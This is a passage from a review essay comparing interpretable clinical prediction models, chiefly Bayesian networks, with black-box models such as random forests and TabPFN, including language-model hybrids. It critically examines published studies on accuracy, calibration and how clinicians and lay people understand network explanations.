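Another reply is to extract a readable model from the black box and use that instead. The usual method, distillation, trains a simple model to reproduce the black box's predictions. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each value of each predictor and converts the total into a risk.

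They used American registry records of 50,356 adults who had heart transplants between 2000 and 2022, of whom 10% died within a year. They trained models on transplants up to 2016, tuned them on those from 2017 to 2019, and tested them on 9,255 later patients. The five source models were a published risk score, logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost.

To make each chart, a program calculated how the source model's prediction changed with one predictor, or with a pair, while averaging over the rest. A second program then chose and weighted these curves according to which patients had actually died. Pigot and colleagues say their method is not distillation because the black box determines only the shapes of the curves. As a check, they applied the method to the published score, and the curves for bilirubin and kidney function changed in steps at the thresholds in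 that score's definition.

Each chart had to keep at least 90% of its source model's above-chance ability to rank patients who died above those who survived. The source models had areas under the curve of 0.619 to 0.646, where 0.5 is chance, so a chart made from the best model needed an area of at least about 0.631. All five charts, which had between 9 and 30 terms, passed. Their areas differed from those of their source models by −0.003 to +0.011.

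Shorter charts did worse, and none passed when the researchers reduced them to between 5 and 11 terms. When the researchers relearned the curves from the patients' outcomes, two of these shorter charts passed, those from logistic regression and XGBoost.

The charts show that a black box can be replaced, but the study gives little reason to build one in the first place, because an ordinary additive model trained directly on the same data reached 0.645 with 22 terms, about as good as the best black box. Every model in the study, including the charts, ranked Black and Hispanic recipients less accurately than white recipients. Pigot and colleagues have not tested whether the charts change what a transplant team decides.

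### What a network adds to a score

A hospital that rejects black boxes can therefore choose a scoring system instead of a Bayesian network. Scoring systems add up whole-number points. Doctors have written hundreds of them, and algorithms can now choose the points. One of Rudin's examples predicts rearrest from five items. It adds one point for each of four items, such as having two or more prior arrests, and subtracts one for being 40 or older at release. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of rearrest, and a total of 3 means an 88% risk.

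Additive models are more flexible because they replace the points with a curve for each variable, and the explainable boosting machine also allows selected pairs of variables to interact. Rule lists work through a series of if-then conditions. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes such rules as a short computer program, then revises them based on their errors. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to leading methods on hospital and biobank data, and a reviewer can read every version of the program.

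A simple Bayesian network can be equivalent to a scoring system. In the ward example, a patient starts with log odds of infection of −1.39. Fever adds 2.08 and raised CRP adds 1.50, for a total of about 2.20, or a 90% chance of infection. If the doctor only wants to know the chance of infection, and always has both results, a two-item score would give her the same information as the network.

A Bayesian network has an advantage over an infection score when the clinician's question changes. If the CRP result has not come back, she can leave it out, while a score needs a separate rule for missing results. She can also use the network to estimate how likely the CRP is to be high, or to find which test would be most informative. A score cannot do either because it has only one output.

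The network also represents how the findings relate to each other. A positive hepatitis test makes a gallstone less likely only if the doctor knows that the patient has jaundice, so a score with fixed points for hepatitis would be wrong for some patients. An additive model could include a term for the combination of the two findings, but the term would not explain why the effect changes. The network shows the reason with two arrows into Jaundice, one from each disease. However, its builders must get many more relationships right, and a single prediction from complete data is easier to check with a ten-item score.

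### A Bayesian network around a language model

Leonelli thinks Rudin's advice no longer covers the most important case. A hospital can replace a random forest with an additive model, but neither model can read a referral letter, and Leonelli writes that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He proposes the Glassbox Framework, which keeps the language model for reading and writing and gives the reasoning to a Bayesian network.

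In this design, experts and the responsible authorities first agree on the network. The language model reads a document and proposes a value for each variable. The network checks whether these values are consistent and, if they are not, sends a specific question back to the language model. Once the values are consistent, the network calculates the result, and a language model puts it into words. The system keeps a record of every step for audits and appeals.

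Leonelli has not built the system but illustrates this with an invented benefit claim. The language model identifies the applicant as unemployed but also finds weak signs of a regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the language model resolves it by rereading the bank statements and employer references. The network then calculates a 0.87 probability that the applicant is eligible.

He specifies that the language model's readings should enter the network as virtual evidence, which shifts a variable's probability without fixing its value. Suppose a patient on the ward writes that she "felt hot last night", and that patients with a fever are three times as likely to write this as patients without one. Her chance of infection would rise from 20% to 35% if the network treated her words as virtual evidence, compared with 67% if it treated fever as certain.

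Two teams tested medical systems of this general kind in 2026, both with simulated patients. In *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), the language model only phrases questions and interprets answers. A simple Bayesian model, which treats findings as independent once the disease is known, chooses each question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. It gives a diagnosis only when one disease passes a set probability. In a test with 50 simulated patients, the system was right for 78%, compared with 60% for the best language models working alone.

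Much of that lead may have come from better information, because the Bayesian model took its probabilities from about a million records in the same synthetic collection as the test patients. Kesmen and colleagues also tested the system with probabilities from a leading language model instead. A cheaper model with the Bayesian module then matched the leading model's accuracy on the cases it diagnosed, at about a tenth of the cost per token. The system can't diagnose a disease missing from its list, or use anything a patient mentions that doesn't answer the current question.

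*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to build the network, drawing the arrows from medical reference pages and estimating the probabilities itself. With this network, a small language model ranked the right diagnosis first in 48% of 882 synthetic cases, up from 37% without it. The much stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70% alone and 67% with the network. On 197 cases based on real hospital notes, the network raised the small model's score from 38% to 49%, while Gemini's barely changed, from 63% to 64%. For strong models, the reason to add a network therefore has to be transparency, but that reason is weaker in this design because the language model makes the final diagnosis and can overrule the network.

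The network was also badly overconfident. Saley and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the probability of its top diagnosis and the truth, scored as 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. The gap was 0.39 on the synthetic cases, worse than the 0.25 the network would have scored by always stating 50%. A simple correction lowered it to 0.22. One likely cause of the overconfidence is that the calculation counts related symptoms as separate evidence. Replacing the automatically drawn arrows with arrows derived from a million cases improved diagnosis more than replacing the probabilities afterwards did.

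These tests are relevant to problems that Leonelli leaves unsolved. He has no general method for turning a language model's output into likelihood ratios, because its scores for words are not probabilities of medical facts. Kesmen and colleagues avoid this problem by having the language model choose one of five labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", each with a fixed weight. Leonelli also leaves open when the exchange between the network and the language model should stop, how experts should settle disagreements about the graph, and how much of a network built for one field could be reused in another.

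The language model's reading mistakes may be the hardest to detect. If it regularly misses the phrases that indicate a condition, the network's inferences will be valid but based on false information, and nothing in its graph or tables will show the error. A network with a wrong graph can also produce a complete and consistent record of how it reached its conclusion. Leonelli warns that such a record may carry more authority than a language model's answer alone, which would make the error harder to challenge.

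## Does choosing a Bayesian network cost accuracy?

Rudin expects readable models to predict about as well as black boxes on most tables of patient data. If she is wrong about Bayesian networks, a hospital that chooses one gets a more transparent model but worse predictions. Few studies have compared Bayesian networks with black boxes directly. In some, the network did about as well as a random forest or better, and in one it did much worse.

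Accuracy has two parts. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Doubling every patient's predicted risk, for example from 5% to 10%, would not change the model's AUC but would lead doctors to treat too many people.

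### COVID-19 triage in Pavia

*Bayesian Networks in the Management of Hospital Admissions* (Nicora, Catalano and colleagues, 2024) compares a Bayesian network with a random forest at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Both models predicted whether doctors would admit a COVID-19 patient or send them home. The data came from 660 patients in the first wave of the pandemic, half of whom had been admitted. The researchers set aside 66 of these patients for testing, then tested both models again on 462 patients from the third wave, a year later.

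They began with a small graph of how they thought doctors decide, with arrows to the decision from age, sex and breathing difficulty. This graph recognised 85% of the patients whom doctors admitted but only about 20% of those they sent home. The researchers therefore used hill climbing to add the other variables, which gave these results:

| Patients | Model | AUC | Correct overall | Correct among admitted | Correct among sent home |
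|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave (66) | Bayesian network | 0.80 | 76% | 78% | 73% |
| First wave (66) | Random forest | 0.76 | 71% | 72% | 69% |
| Third wave (462) | Bayesian network | 0.80 | 71% | 65% | 82% |
| Third wave (462) | Random forest | 0.83 | 75% | 71% | 82% |

The network classified about three more patients correctly than the forest in the first wave, but the forest classified about 18 more correctly in the third. Nicora and colleagues found no significant difference in either wave, but their p-value of 0.7 for the third wave doesn't fit their table. Even if the two models had never misjudged the same patient, a gap of 18 would give a p-value of about 0.3, and any shared mistakes would make the p-value smaller. The forest may therefore have had a small but real advantage on the later patients.

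Neither model was impressive in the third wave. Doctors admitted 68% of patients, so admitting everyone would have matched their decisions 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the network. Nicora and colleagues did not report calibration. They also judged the models against the doctors' decisions, which could be wrong. Patients whom doctors sent home against the network's prediction more often became moderately or severely ill later.

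The network was only partly transparent. Five of its 24 inputs were scores that a commercial deep learning program had given chest X-rays for features such as fluid and lung opacity. Most of these scores had a direct link to the decision. A doctor could see how much lung opacity counted, but not why a particular X-ray had received its score.

### Two favourable comparisons

A Bayesian network outperformed three other models in Filamant, Raherinirina and Totohasina (2026), *Bayesian networks for predicting clinical outcomes in COVID-19 patients*. The study covered 124 patients, 25 of whom died, at a hospital in Madagascar with few intensive-care beds. The network predicted death with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for logistic regression and, among black-box models, 0.91 for a random forest and 0.87 for a support vector machine. At the chosen cut-off, the network correctly identified 19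 of the 25 deaths and 96 of the 99 survivors.

These figures come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on nine-tenths of the patients and tests it on the rest. Each test group contained only two or three deaths, and the 95% confidence interval for the network's AUC, 0.91 to 0.99, extends down to the forest's result. Before building the network, Filamant and colleagues searched the cohort for if-then rules to help them choose the arrows, so the test patients may have influenced the graph. The network's AUC of 0.94 for severe illness is even less informative because the researchers defined severe illness partly by a high score on qSOFA, a bedside checklist, and qSOFA is also a parent of severity in the network.

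They did not report calibration here either, and their way of filling the probability tables could have worsened it. To avoid probabilities of zero, they added one imaginary patient to each possible outcome. If only three patients had a certain combination of parent values and all three survived, the table would still give the next such patient a 20% risk of death.

The other favourable comparison concerns failed blood clotting (coagulopathy) in injured patients. A French team had used logistic regression to design a score with five yes-or-no items, and had dismissed an existing 14-variable network as too complex for early use. The network's own builders replied in a letter, *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression* (Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues, 2024). They reported an AUC of 0.93 for the network and 0.83 for the French score. The Brier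 score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was also better (lower) for the network, at 0.06 compared with 0.115.

These results come from different groups of patients, so they can't show that the network is better. The five-item score, for example, had an AUC of 0.80 in one group and 0.93 in another. Brier scores also depend on how common the condition is. A model that gave every patient the average risk would score 0.09 where 10% of patients had coagulopathy and 0.16 where 20% did, although it couldn't distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients in either group.

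### How experts can make up for missing cases

There are still good reasons to expect networks to do well on small tables of data. The graph reduces the number of probabilities to estimate, from 31 to 10 in the lung cancer network, so each estimate draws on more patients. Experts and published studies can also supply probabilities for kinds of patients who rarely appear in the data. Wohlgemut and colleagues argue that this reduces overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

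Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients and wants to estimate the risk of cancer for non-smokers with high exposure to pollution. At the frequencies in the lung cancer network, about 35 of the patients would be in this group. Their true risk is 2%, so there is roughly an even chance that none of them has cancer. If none does, the estimate from the records alone would be zero. If a specialist puts the risk at 2% and the network's builders give her opinion the weight of 100 patients, the combined estimate would be 2 cases in 135, or 1.5%.

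The same calculation shows how an expert's wrong guess can distort the estimate. If the specialist had said 10%, the estimate would be 7.4%, nearly four times the true risk. In a real case, the expert knowledge in the Pavia researchers' first graph was too simple to predict well without more help from the data.

### Predicting before all the results are in

When a finding is missing, a Bayesian network averages over its possible values. On the hypothetical ward, a patient with a fever has a 90% chance of infection if her CRP is high and a 20% chance if it is normal. Before the result arrives, the network calculates a 67% chance that her CRP is high. Her chance of infection is therefore 0.67 × 90% + 0.33 × 20%, or about 67%.

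A cruder program might assume that the missing CRP is normal, the most common result on the ward, and put her chance of infection at only 20%. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Agard, Roman and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from intensive care. A patient has a fever of 39.1 °C and a high lactate, while the white cell count, CRP and blood cultures are still pending. The network can estimate the risk of sepsis at once and revise it as each result comes back.

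The coagulopathy network provides some evidence that this works in practice. In a small prospective evaluation, its AUC was 0.77 within seconds of the patient's arrival, 0.84 within three minutes, and 0.87 after 6 to 15 minutes, when blood gas results were available. These figures are lower than the 0.93 that Wohlgemut and colleagues compared with the rival score, but they are more relevant to an emergency doctor. In the Madagascar study, removing 10%, 20% and 30% of the inputs changed the predictions by an average of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.14. The loss of accuracy could have been larger or smaller than these changes.

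Averaging over a missing result assumes that its absence is uninformative. But doctors order tests because they are worried, so an untested patient may be healthier than her other findings suggest. A network can account for this only if its builders add a node for whether the doctor ordered the test.

Other models can handle missing values too. Statisticians routinely estimate missing values before using logistic regression, although Wohlgemut and colleagues say that it cannot work with missing variables. TabPFN, a black-box model for tables of data, has handled missing values since its second version, according to its developers' report *TabPFN-3* (2026). The Bayesian network's remaining advantage is that it fills in missing values without a separate procedure, using probabilities a doctor can check.

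### Images, text, signals and very long tables

Bayesian networks work best when each variable means something by itself. A single pixel of an X-ray has no fixed meaning, since the same pixel may show lung in one patient and rib in another. No expert could draw useful arrows between a million pixels, which is why the Pavia team needed a deep network. Free text presents the same problem, and the systems in the previous section dealt with it by using a language model to process the text before the Bayesian network.

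Signals that change over time are a partial exception. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same graph for each time step, with arrows from one step to the next, so it can detect a rise in a patient's lactate. Agard and colleagues, who favour these models, cite one that detected sepsis early with an AUC of 0.94. They acknowledge that dividing a measurement such as lactate into ranges loses detail, and that keeping the exact values usually requires assumptions about their distribution.

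Bayesian networks have trouble with very many variables because their probability tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no outcome with 20 yes-or-no parents needs more than a million probabilities. Structure learning avoids this by keeping only a few parents, and so drops many weak influences. A random forest or a set of boosted trees can combine hundreds of weak influences without such a table.

### The new black boxes

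For years, the strongest models for tables of data were boosted trees such as XGBoost, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of those before it. According to *TabPFN-3*, tabular foundation models have now overtaken boosted trees on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks. One such model, TabPFN, is a large neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It reads a hospital's records as a prompt and predicts a new patient's risk without further training.

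This matters for Bayesian networks because small data sets were supposed to be their strong point. The artificial tables serve some of the same purpose as an expert's opinion, since they give the model reasonable starting assumptions before it receives any patient data. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, a study with a small sample, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for a random forest and 0.73 for logistic regression.

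Results on clinical data are more mixed than the developers' benchmarks suggest. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, tested TabPFN 2.5 against twelve older models on twelve tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. TabPFN 2.5 beat the best older model on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found that the newer TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on a diabetes data set (0.842 to 0.828) but lost on two intensive-care data sets (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792).

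*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on eight data sets from a Chinese hospital. TabPFN and CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, did best overall. On one data set, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.887 and logistic regression 0.831. On another, logistic regression came within 0.001 of the best model. The accuracy lost by using a simple model therefore depends heavily on the task.

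A model that discriminates well at one hospital may do less well at another. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, the AUC fell from 0.964 in internal testing to 0.858 at another hospital.

Calibration is harder to study because nobody knows a real patient's true risk. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore simulated patients with known true risks. In the main scenarios, three foundation models were clearly better calibrated than a version of logistic regression designed for rare events only when there were 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. In a second set of randomly drawn scenarios, the foundation models had a clear advantage in 25% to 38% of these scenarios, mostly those with few patients and many variables. Even 3,000 patients often weren't enough for any of the models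 to estimate risk reliably.

Ebrahim also tested the models on real data in which the outcome was much more common in one population than in another, and all of them failed. In the sepsis data, where the outcome rate rose from 4.9% in one population to 19% in the other, the average error in predicted risk was 12 to 14 percentage points for logistic regression and the foundation models. Adjusting the predictions using data from 500 local patients reduced this error to about 3 points.

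A Bayesian network would have the same problem, but its builders might be able to correct it by changing one number. If 5% of patients on the ward had an infection instead of 20%, a patient with fever and a high CRP would have a 65% chance of infection instead of 90%. A doctor could enter the new figure herself. This works only if the other probability tables are still accurate, and it is harder when the outcome has parents in the network, as the admission decision did in Pavia.

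None of the benchmarks by Shaktah, Wu and Ebrahim includes a Bayesian network, so it is unknown how one would rank against the newest black boxes. Logistic regression's results give a rough indication, because the simplest Bayesian networks also add up a weight for each finding. They suggest that a network might have almost the same AUC as a black box on some hospital data sets and an AUC about 0.05 lower on others.

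### A network that shared its doctors' mistakes

The clearest case of a Bayesian network being outperformed comes from Gamma Knife radiosurgery, which treats brain tumours with focused radiation. Before recommending it, surgeons want to know how long a patient is likely to live. Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians*, used the records of about 1,740 Japanese patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. An algorithm generated a graph, an expert neurosurgeon revised it, and four other doctors approved it. The network and six neurosurgeons then predicted survival for the same 350 test patients.

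| | Average error (months) | Root mean square error (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 8.96 | 14.90 |
| Six neurosurgeons | 7.17 to 10.64 | 12.95 to 14.36 |
| Random forest | 6.74 | 10.84 |

Uchiyama and colleagues describe the network as within the doctors' range, but this is true only of its average error. Its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was higher than that of all six doctors. It was also higher than the error from predicting the test group's average survival for everyone, which would have been about 13.4 months.

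The forest's figures come from cross-validation, so they are not strictly comparable. Survival varied slightly less in those patients, but not enough to explain the four-month gap. Median survival was only seven months, and Uchiyama and colleagues concede that the gap may matter clinically.

Both the network and the surgeons badly underestimated how long the longest survivors would live. Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect the limits of medical knowledge, since the surgeons and the network failed on the same patients. A simpler explanation is that any model that explains little of the variation will predict something near the average, which is too low for patients who live unusually long. Another is that the network sorted survival into a few ranges, which grouped very long survivors with merely long ones. The researchers did not report whether the forest made the same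 mistakes, so they can't tell whether the errors come from gaps in medical knowledge or from this particular graph.

The study still exposes a weakness in the common practice of judging a network by whether it matches expert opinion. Uchiyama and colleagues count it in the network's favour that its most influential factors matched the expert's intuition. But the expert had shaped the graph, so some agreement was to be expected, and the network predicted poorly despite that agreement. Clinicians who inspect a graph can find mistakes they recognise, but they are unlikely to notice one that reflects their own false beliefs.

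Agreement also makes a model less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor and a model are each wrong for 20% of patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong for only 4%, and their disagreements will draw attention to most of the other errors. If they are wrong for the same 20%, the model will confirm every mistake the doctor makes.

### Can a less accurate model be better for patients?

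The philosopher Alex London argues that accuracy should come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a prediction helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly. Some clinicians may refuse to use a model they can't understand. Even if that is a prejudice, it gives designers a reason to build models that clinicians will accept. Hatherley and colleagues add that the clinicians may be right, because better predictions do not necessarily improve patients' health. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the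 tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is more common among experts, after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on how often doctors follow each model's warnings. Suppose doctors recognise 60 of every 100 patients who are about to deteriorate. If they followed every warning, a black box would raise this to 80 and a network to 75. If they followed 80% of the network's useful warnings, they would recognise 72 patients. The black box would do better only if they followed more than 60% of its useful warnings. If they followed 50%, they would recognise 70 patients.

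A less accurate model can be better for patients, but only if its transparency makes doctors use it enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues offer no trial in which this happened, and some of their evidence points the other way. For example, in one study, members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. Agard and colleagues, who prefer Bayesian networks, describe TREWS, a sepsis alarm that they say is not fully explainable. They report that in a prospective study at several hospitals, patients in the group that used it were 18% less likely to die in hospital.

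London's comparison with drugs has a weakness too. Doctors accept lithium without an explanation because studies have shown that it helps patients, whereas a high AUC shows only that a model ranks patients well. If a trial showed that a model improved patients' health, doctors would have a similar reason to accept it, whether it was a black box or a Bayesian network.

The less accurate a Bayesian network is than the alternative, the more its transparency has to increase its use to make up for the gap. In Pavia, the network agreed with the doctors on 71% of third-wave patients and the random forest agreed with them on 75%, so a modest increase in use could make up the difference. The Gamma Knife network made larger errors than the surgeons did, so their predictions would probably get worse if its transparency persuaded them to rely on it.

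## Can doctors and lay people follow a Bayesian network?

A Bayesian network's transparency can make up for lower accuracy only if its users understand it. Only a few studies have examined whether they do, mostly with people who have no medical training. Two of the studies below involved clinicians, 26 in all. Most of the researchers asked participants whether they understood the network, and only two teams tested their understanding.

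### Reading the graph

Babakov and colleagues tested whether lay people can read a graph after a short lesson. They recruited 124 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had at least a technical or community college education, and most knew little about Bayesian networks. They read an introduction based on ASIA, the chest clinic network, and watched a video of probabilities changing as evidence came in. Then they took a five-question quiz. Two questions mainly checked attention, and nearly everyone got them right. The other three were about Bayesian networks themselves, with the five-node lung cancer network as the example:

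| Question | Correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these is an example of a node? | 65% | "The probability that a patient has lung cancer" (22 people) |
| Which variable directly causes which? | 84% | Breathlessness causes lung cancer (10 people) |
| Could an abnormal X-ray result affect other nodes? | 85% | No, because no arrows leave the X-ray node (15 people) |

The mistake about the X-ray is more serious than the one about nodes, which is fairly harmless because each node does come with probabilities. Someone who thinks that evidence travels only in the direction of the arrows would conclude that an X-ray result cannot change the probability of cancer, and so could not use the network for diagnosis. The introduction had covered this point explicitly. It left out reasoning about two causes of the same effect, which Babakov and colleagues thought too difficult for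 the general public, so the quiz doesn't show whether people understand colliders.

In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed a Bayesian network to 20 people from various professions, eight of whom had never heard of Bayesian networks. The participants played detectives in a murder case. They saw the plain network and four explanations of it, each made by a different method, and 11 of the 20 said the plain network gave them the most insight. But participants complained nine times that some of the displays did not explain their percentages, and seven times that some did not explain their arrows.

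People can feel that they understand a network and still misread it. Butz explains in her thesis that the study measured whether people confidently said they understood, regardless of whether they had grasped the causes. A detective who accused the wrong person without hesitation would have counted as a success for the display.

### Working out what a finding does

A user who can read the arrows still has to work out how much each finding matters. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do this, using questions that had right and wrong answers. They recruited people in Britain through Prolific and taught them the basics with a network about a car battery. They excluded 55 people who got fewer than half of the tutorial questions right, dropped out or ran out of time, which left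 124.

The researchers randomly divided these 124 into four groups of 30 to 32. One group saw a standard display of the graph and the current probabilities. The other three also saw written explanations, colours and animations on the graph, or both. Everyone answered the same questions about two small invented networks. Each network came in two versions with different correct answers, so that common sense alone would not be enough.

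In one network, visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen can cause a skin condition called Dermascare. The condition can make the skin peel, but so can a genetic mutation, which makes peeling a collider, like jaundice in the gallstone example. One question was how much the peeling would raise the probability of Dermascare if nobody knew about the mutation.

The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were with each kind of help than with the standard display:

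| Type of question | Written | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Findings that interact at a collider | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Effect along one path | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

All nine improvements were statistically significant, and they were smallest for colliders. If someone with the standard display had a 30% chance of answering a collider question correctly, these odds ratios would imply a chance of 53% with visual help, 62% with written help and 69% with both. Across the three types of question, the average gain was between 0.21 and 0.51 marks per question, with one mark for a correct answer.

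These gains exaggerate what an explanation would add in practice. Ordinary software lets a user open the probability tables, or remove the mutation and see how the probability of Dermascare changes. Nyberg and colleagues left out both functions for all four groups, so people with the standard display could not look up many of the answers. The written explanations often contained the answer in the same words as the question, such as "greatly increases". The study therefore mainly shows that people can find an answer when the software supplies it.

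None of the explanations significantly improved answers to three other questions, which required a further step, such as predicting the effect of a new finding that the explanation did not mention. Three questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but Nyberg and colleagues concede that their short training was not enough for this kind of reasoning.

Expertise may not solve the problem either. Nyberg and colleagues cite research in which even experts could not predict how evidence would spread along a long path, or which of several paths would matter most.

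### Sixteen clinicians and ten trauma cases

In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) tested their three-level explanation on 16 clinicians. Each clinician read ten real cases of injured patients, judged the risk of coagulopathy, ranked the findings by importance and wrote down what they would do next. They answered the same questions again after seeing the network's prediction and, for half of the cases, the explanation. The researchers matched the clinicians by expertise and the cases by complexity, so for each case they could compare a clinician who had seen the explanation with a similar one who had not.

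Clinicians who saw the explanation trusted the prediction no more, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.82). They also found the prediction no more useful for confirming or revising their own judgement. Seeing the network's output, with or without the explanation, did not change what the clinicians planned to do.

Clinicians' assessments of risk changed after they saw the output (p = 0.003). Among patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation gave higher, and so more accurate, assessments than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). There was no such benefit among the other patients (p = 0.98). The benefit could easily be a coincidence, because Kyrimi and colleagues made five comparisons between explained and unexplained predictions. If explanations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach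 the 5% level about 23% of the time.

They also report that 71% of the clinicians' responses were similar to the network's explanation, meaning that the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician considered important. This standard is easy to meet, because the program normally lists at least half of a patient's findings and the measure did not penalize it for listing extra ones. If a patient had ten findings, the program listed five at random and the clinician named four, at least two of her four would be on the list 74% of the time. If she named three or five, the chance that the list included at least half of them would be 50%. The 71% figure is therefore only weak evidence that the network and the clinicians reasoned alike.

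The clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear. They liked the short list of findings at the first level but found the third level too wordy. One suggested colour coding for use "in the heat of battle". Another asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level but only partly supported the conclusion at the third. Someone else wondered whether a lactate of 4.5 could count against coagulopathy while 4.6 counted for it.

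Kyrimi and colleagues give several reasons why the explanation changed so little. The clinicians were very experienced, and the predictions almost always matched what they expected. Emergency teams also take much the same first steps with most badly injured patients, such as examining them, giving blood and ordering scans, so a better estimate of one risk might not change the plan.

Another limitation is that a separate group of clinicians had selected only cases that the network classified correctly. Users need an explanation most when a prediction is wrong, because the explanation might show them why they should ignore the prediction, but this trial could not test that. It also compared two ways of presenting the same network, so it can't show whether clinicians would trust a Bayesian network more than a black box.

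### Which explanations do people prefer?

Lay people liked the three-level explanation even less than the clinicians did. Butz and colleagues included an earlier version of it in their murder case, and 13 of the 20 participants could not draw a conclusion from it. The most successful of the four explanations described the evidence as competing stories about what had happened, and 12 people reached a conclusion from it without doubts. However, the comparison favoured this method because its inventors had designed it for legal evidence and the murder network was their own example. A 2022 journal article, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience*, also describes the study as a test of perceived understanding.

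Sevilla and colleagues compared their factor arguments, which describe the routes from the findings to the conclusion, with the three-level explanation and with a plain display of the network before and after the findings. They asked 25 people in computing and engineering to rate each one for the ASIA network, and discarded the answers of four who had rushed or misunderstood the task. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were:

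| Display | Easy to follow | Helped me understand the change |
|---|---|---|
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 |
| Network before and after | 3.63 | 3.24 |
| Three-level explanation | 2.93 | 3.15 |

Some participants could not see why the three-level explanation left out certain findings. Any selective explanation carries this risk, because a user who doesn't know the rule for leaving findings out may think the program didn't use them.

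The participants came from the researchers' own professional network, but they did not know which method the researchers had invented. Only two were experienced users of Bayesian networks. Their ratings also don't show whether factor arguments led to fewer mistakes. This matters because Sevilla and colleagues found in their own tests that the method tends to overstate the strength of the evidence.

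In the main part of their study, Babakov and colleagues used factor arguments with a network about car accidents. In one scenario, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the medical bill was about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated this prediction, then read an explanation and rated the explanation. Most agreed that it helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

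This result is weaker than it sounds. Before the explanation, participants rated whether the prediction was clear and justified and whether it needed explaining. Afterwards, they rated statements about the explanation instead. Nobody rated their trust both before and after, and the study had no comparison group. Babakov and colleagues also analysed only 88 of the 124 participants. They excluded 25 people for getting more than one quiz question wrong, which removed those most likely to find the explanation confusing. They excluded the other 11 for finishing too quickly or giving unusable answers.

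In written comments before the explanation, many participants wanted to know how much each fact had affected the prediction and how the network had weighed facts that supported opposite conclusions. Afterwards, some still asked where the starting probabilities came from. Others were confused because the text described the changes step by step while the diagram showed only the final probabilities. Several wanted to change the facts and see how the prediction changed, which many Bayesian network programs allow.

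In *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, Tesic and Hahn asked human experts to explain a network's conclusions. They report that the experts' explanations exposed the limitations of existing programs and suggested how to improve them.

### A network beside SHAP and a decision tree

The result least favourable to Bayesian networks comes from a hospital in Pavia. For her master's thesis, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (2024), Orłowska surveyed five emergency doctors and five infectious disease doctors. Each doctor assessed ten COVID-19 patients and was shown a prediction of whether each patient should go home or be admitted. Every prediction came with three displays: a bar chart of SHAP values, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network. The doctors rated each display from 1 to 6 for how easy it was to understand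 and how much it helped them decide.

The network came last on both measures, and SHAP came first. The infectious disease doctors almost never chose the network as the best display for a patient, while the emergency doctors chose it about one time in five. The emergency doctors also found the three displays about equally helpful, so the network's poor result for helpfulness came mainly from the infectious disease doctors. In a journal article from the same project, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) also report that clinicians preferred SHAP for its simplicity and that opinions varied with specialty and expertise.

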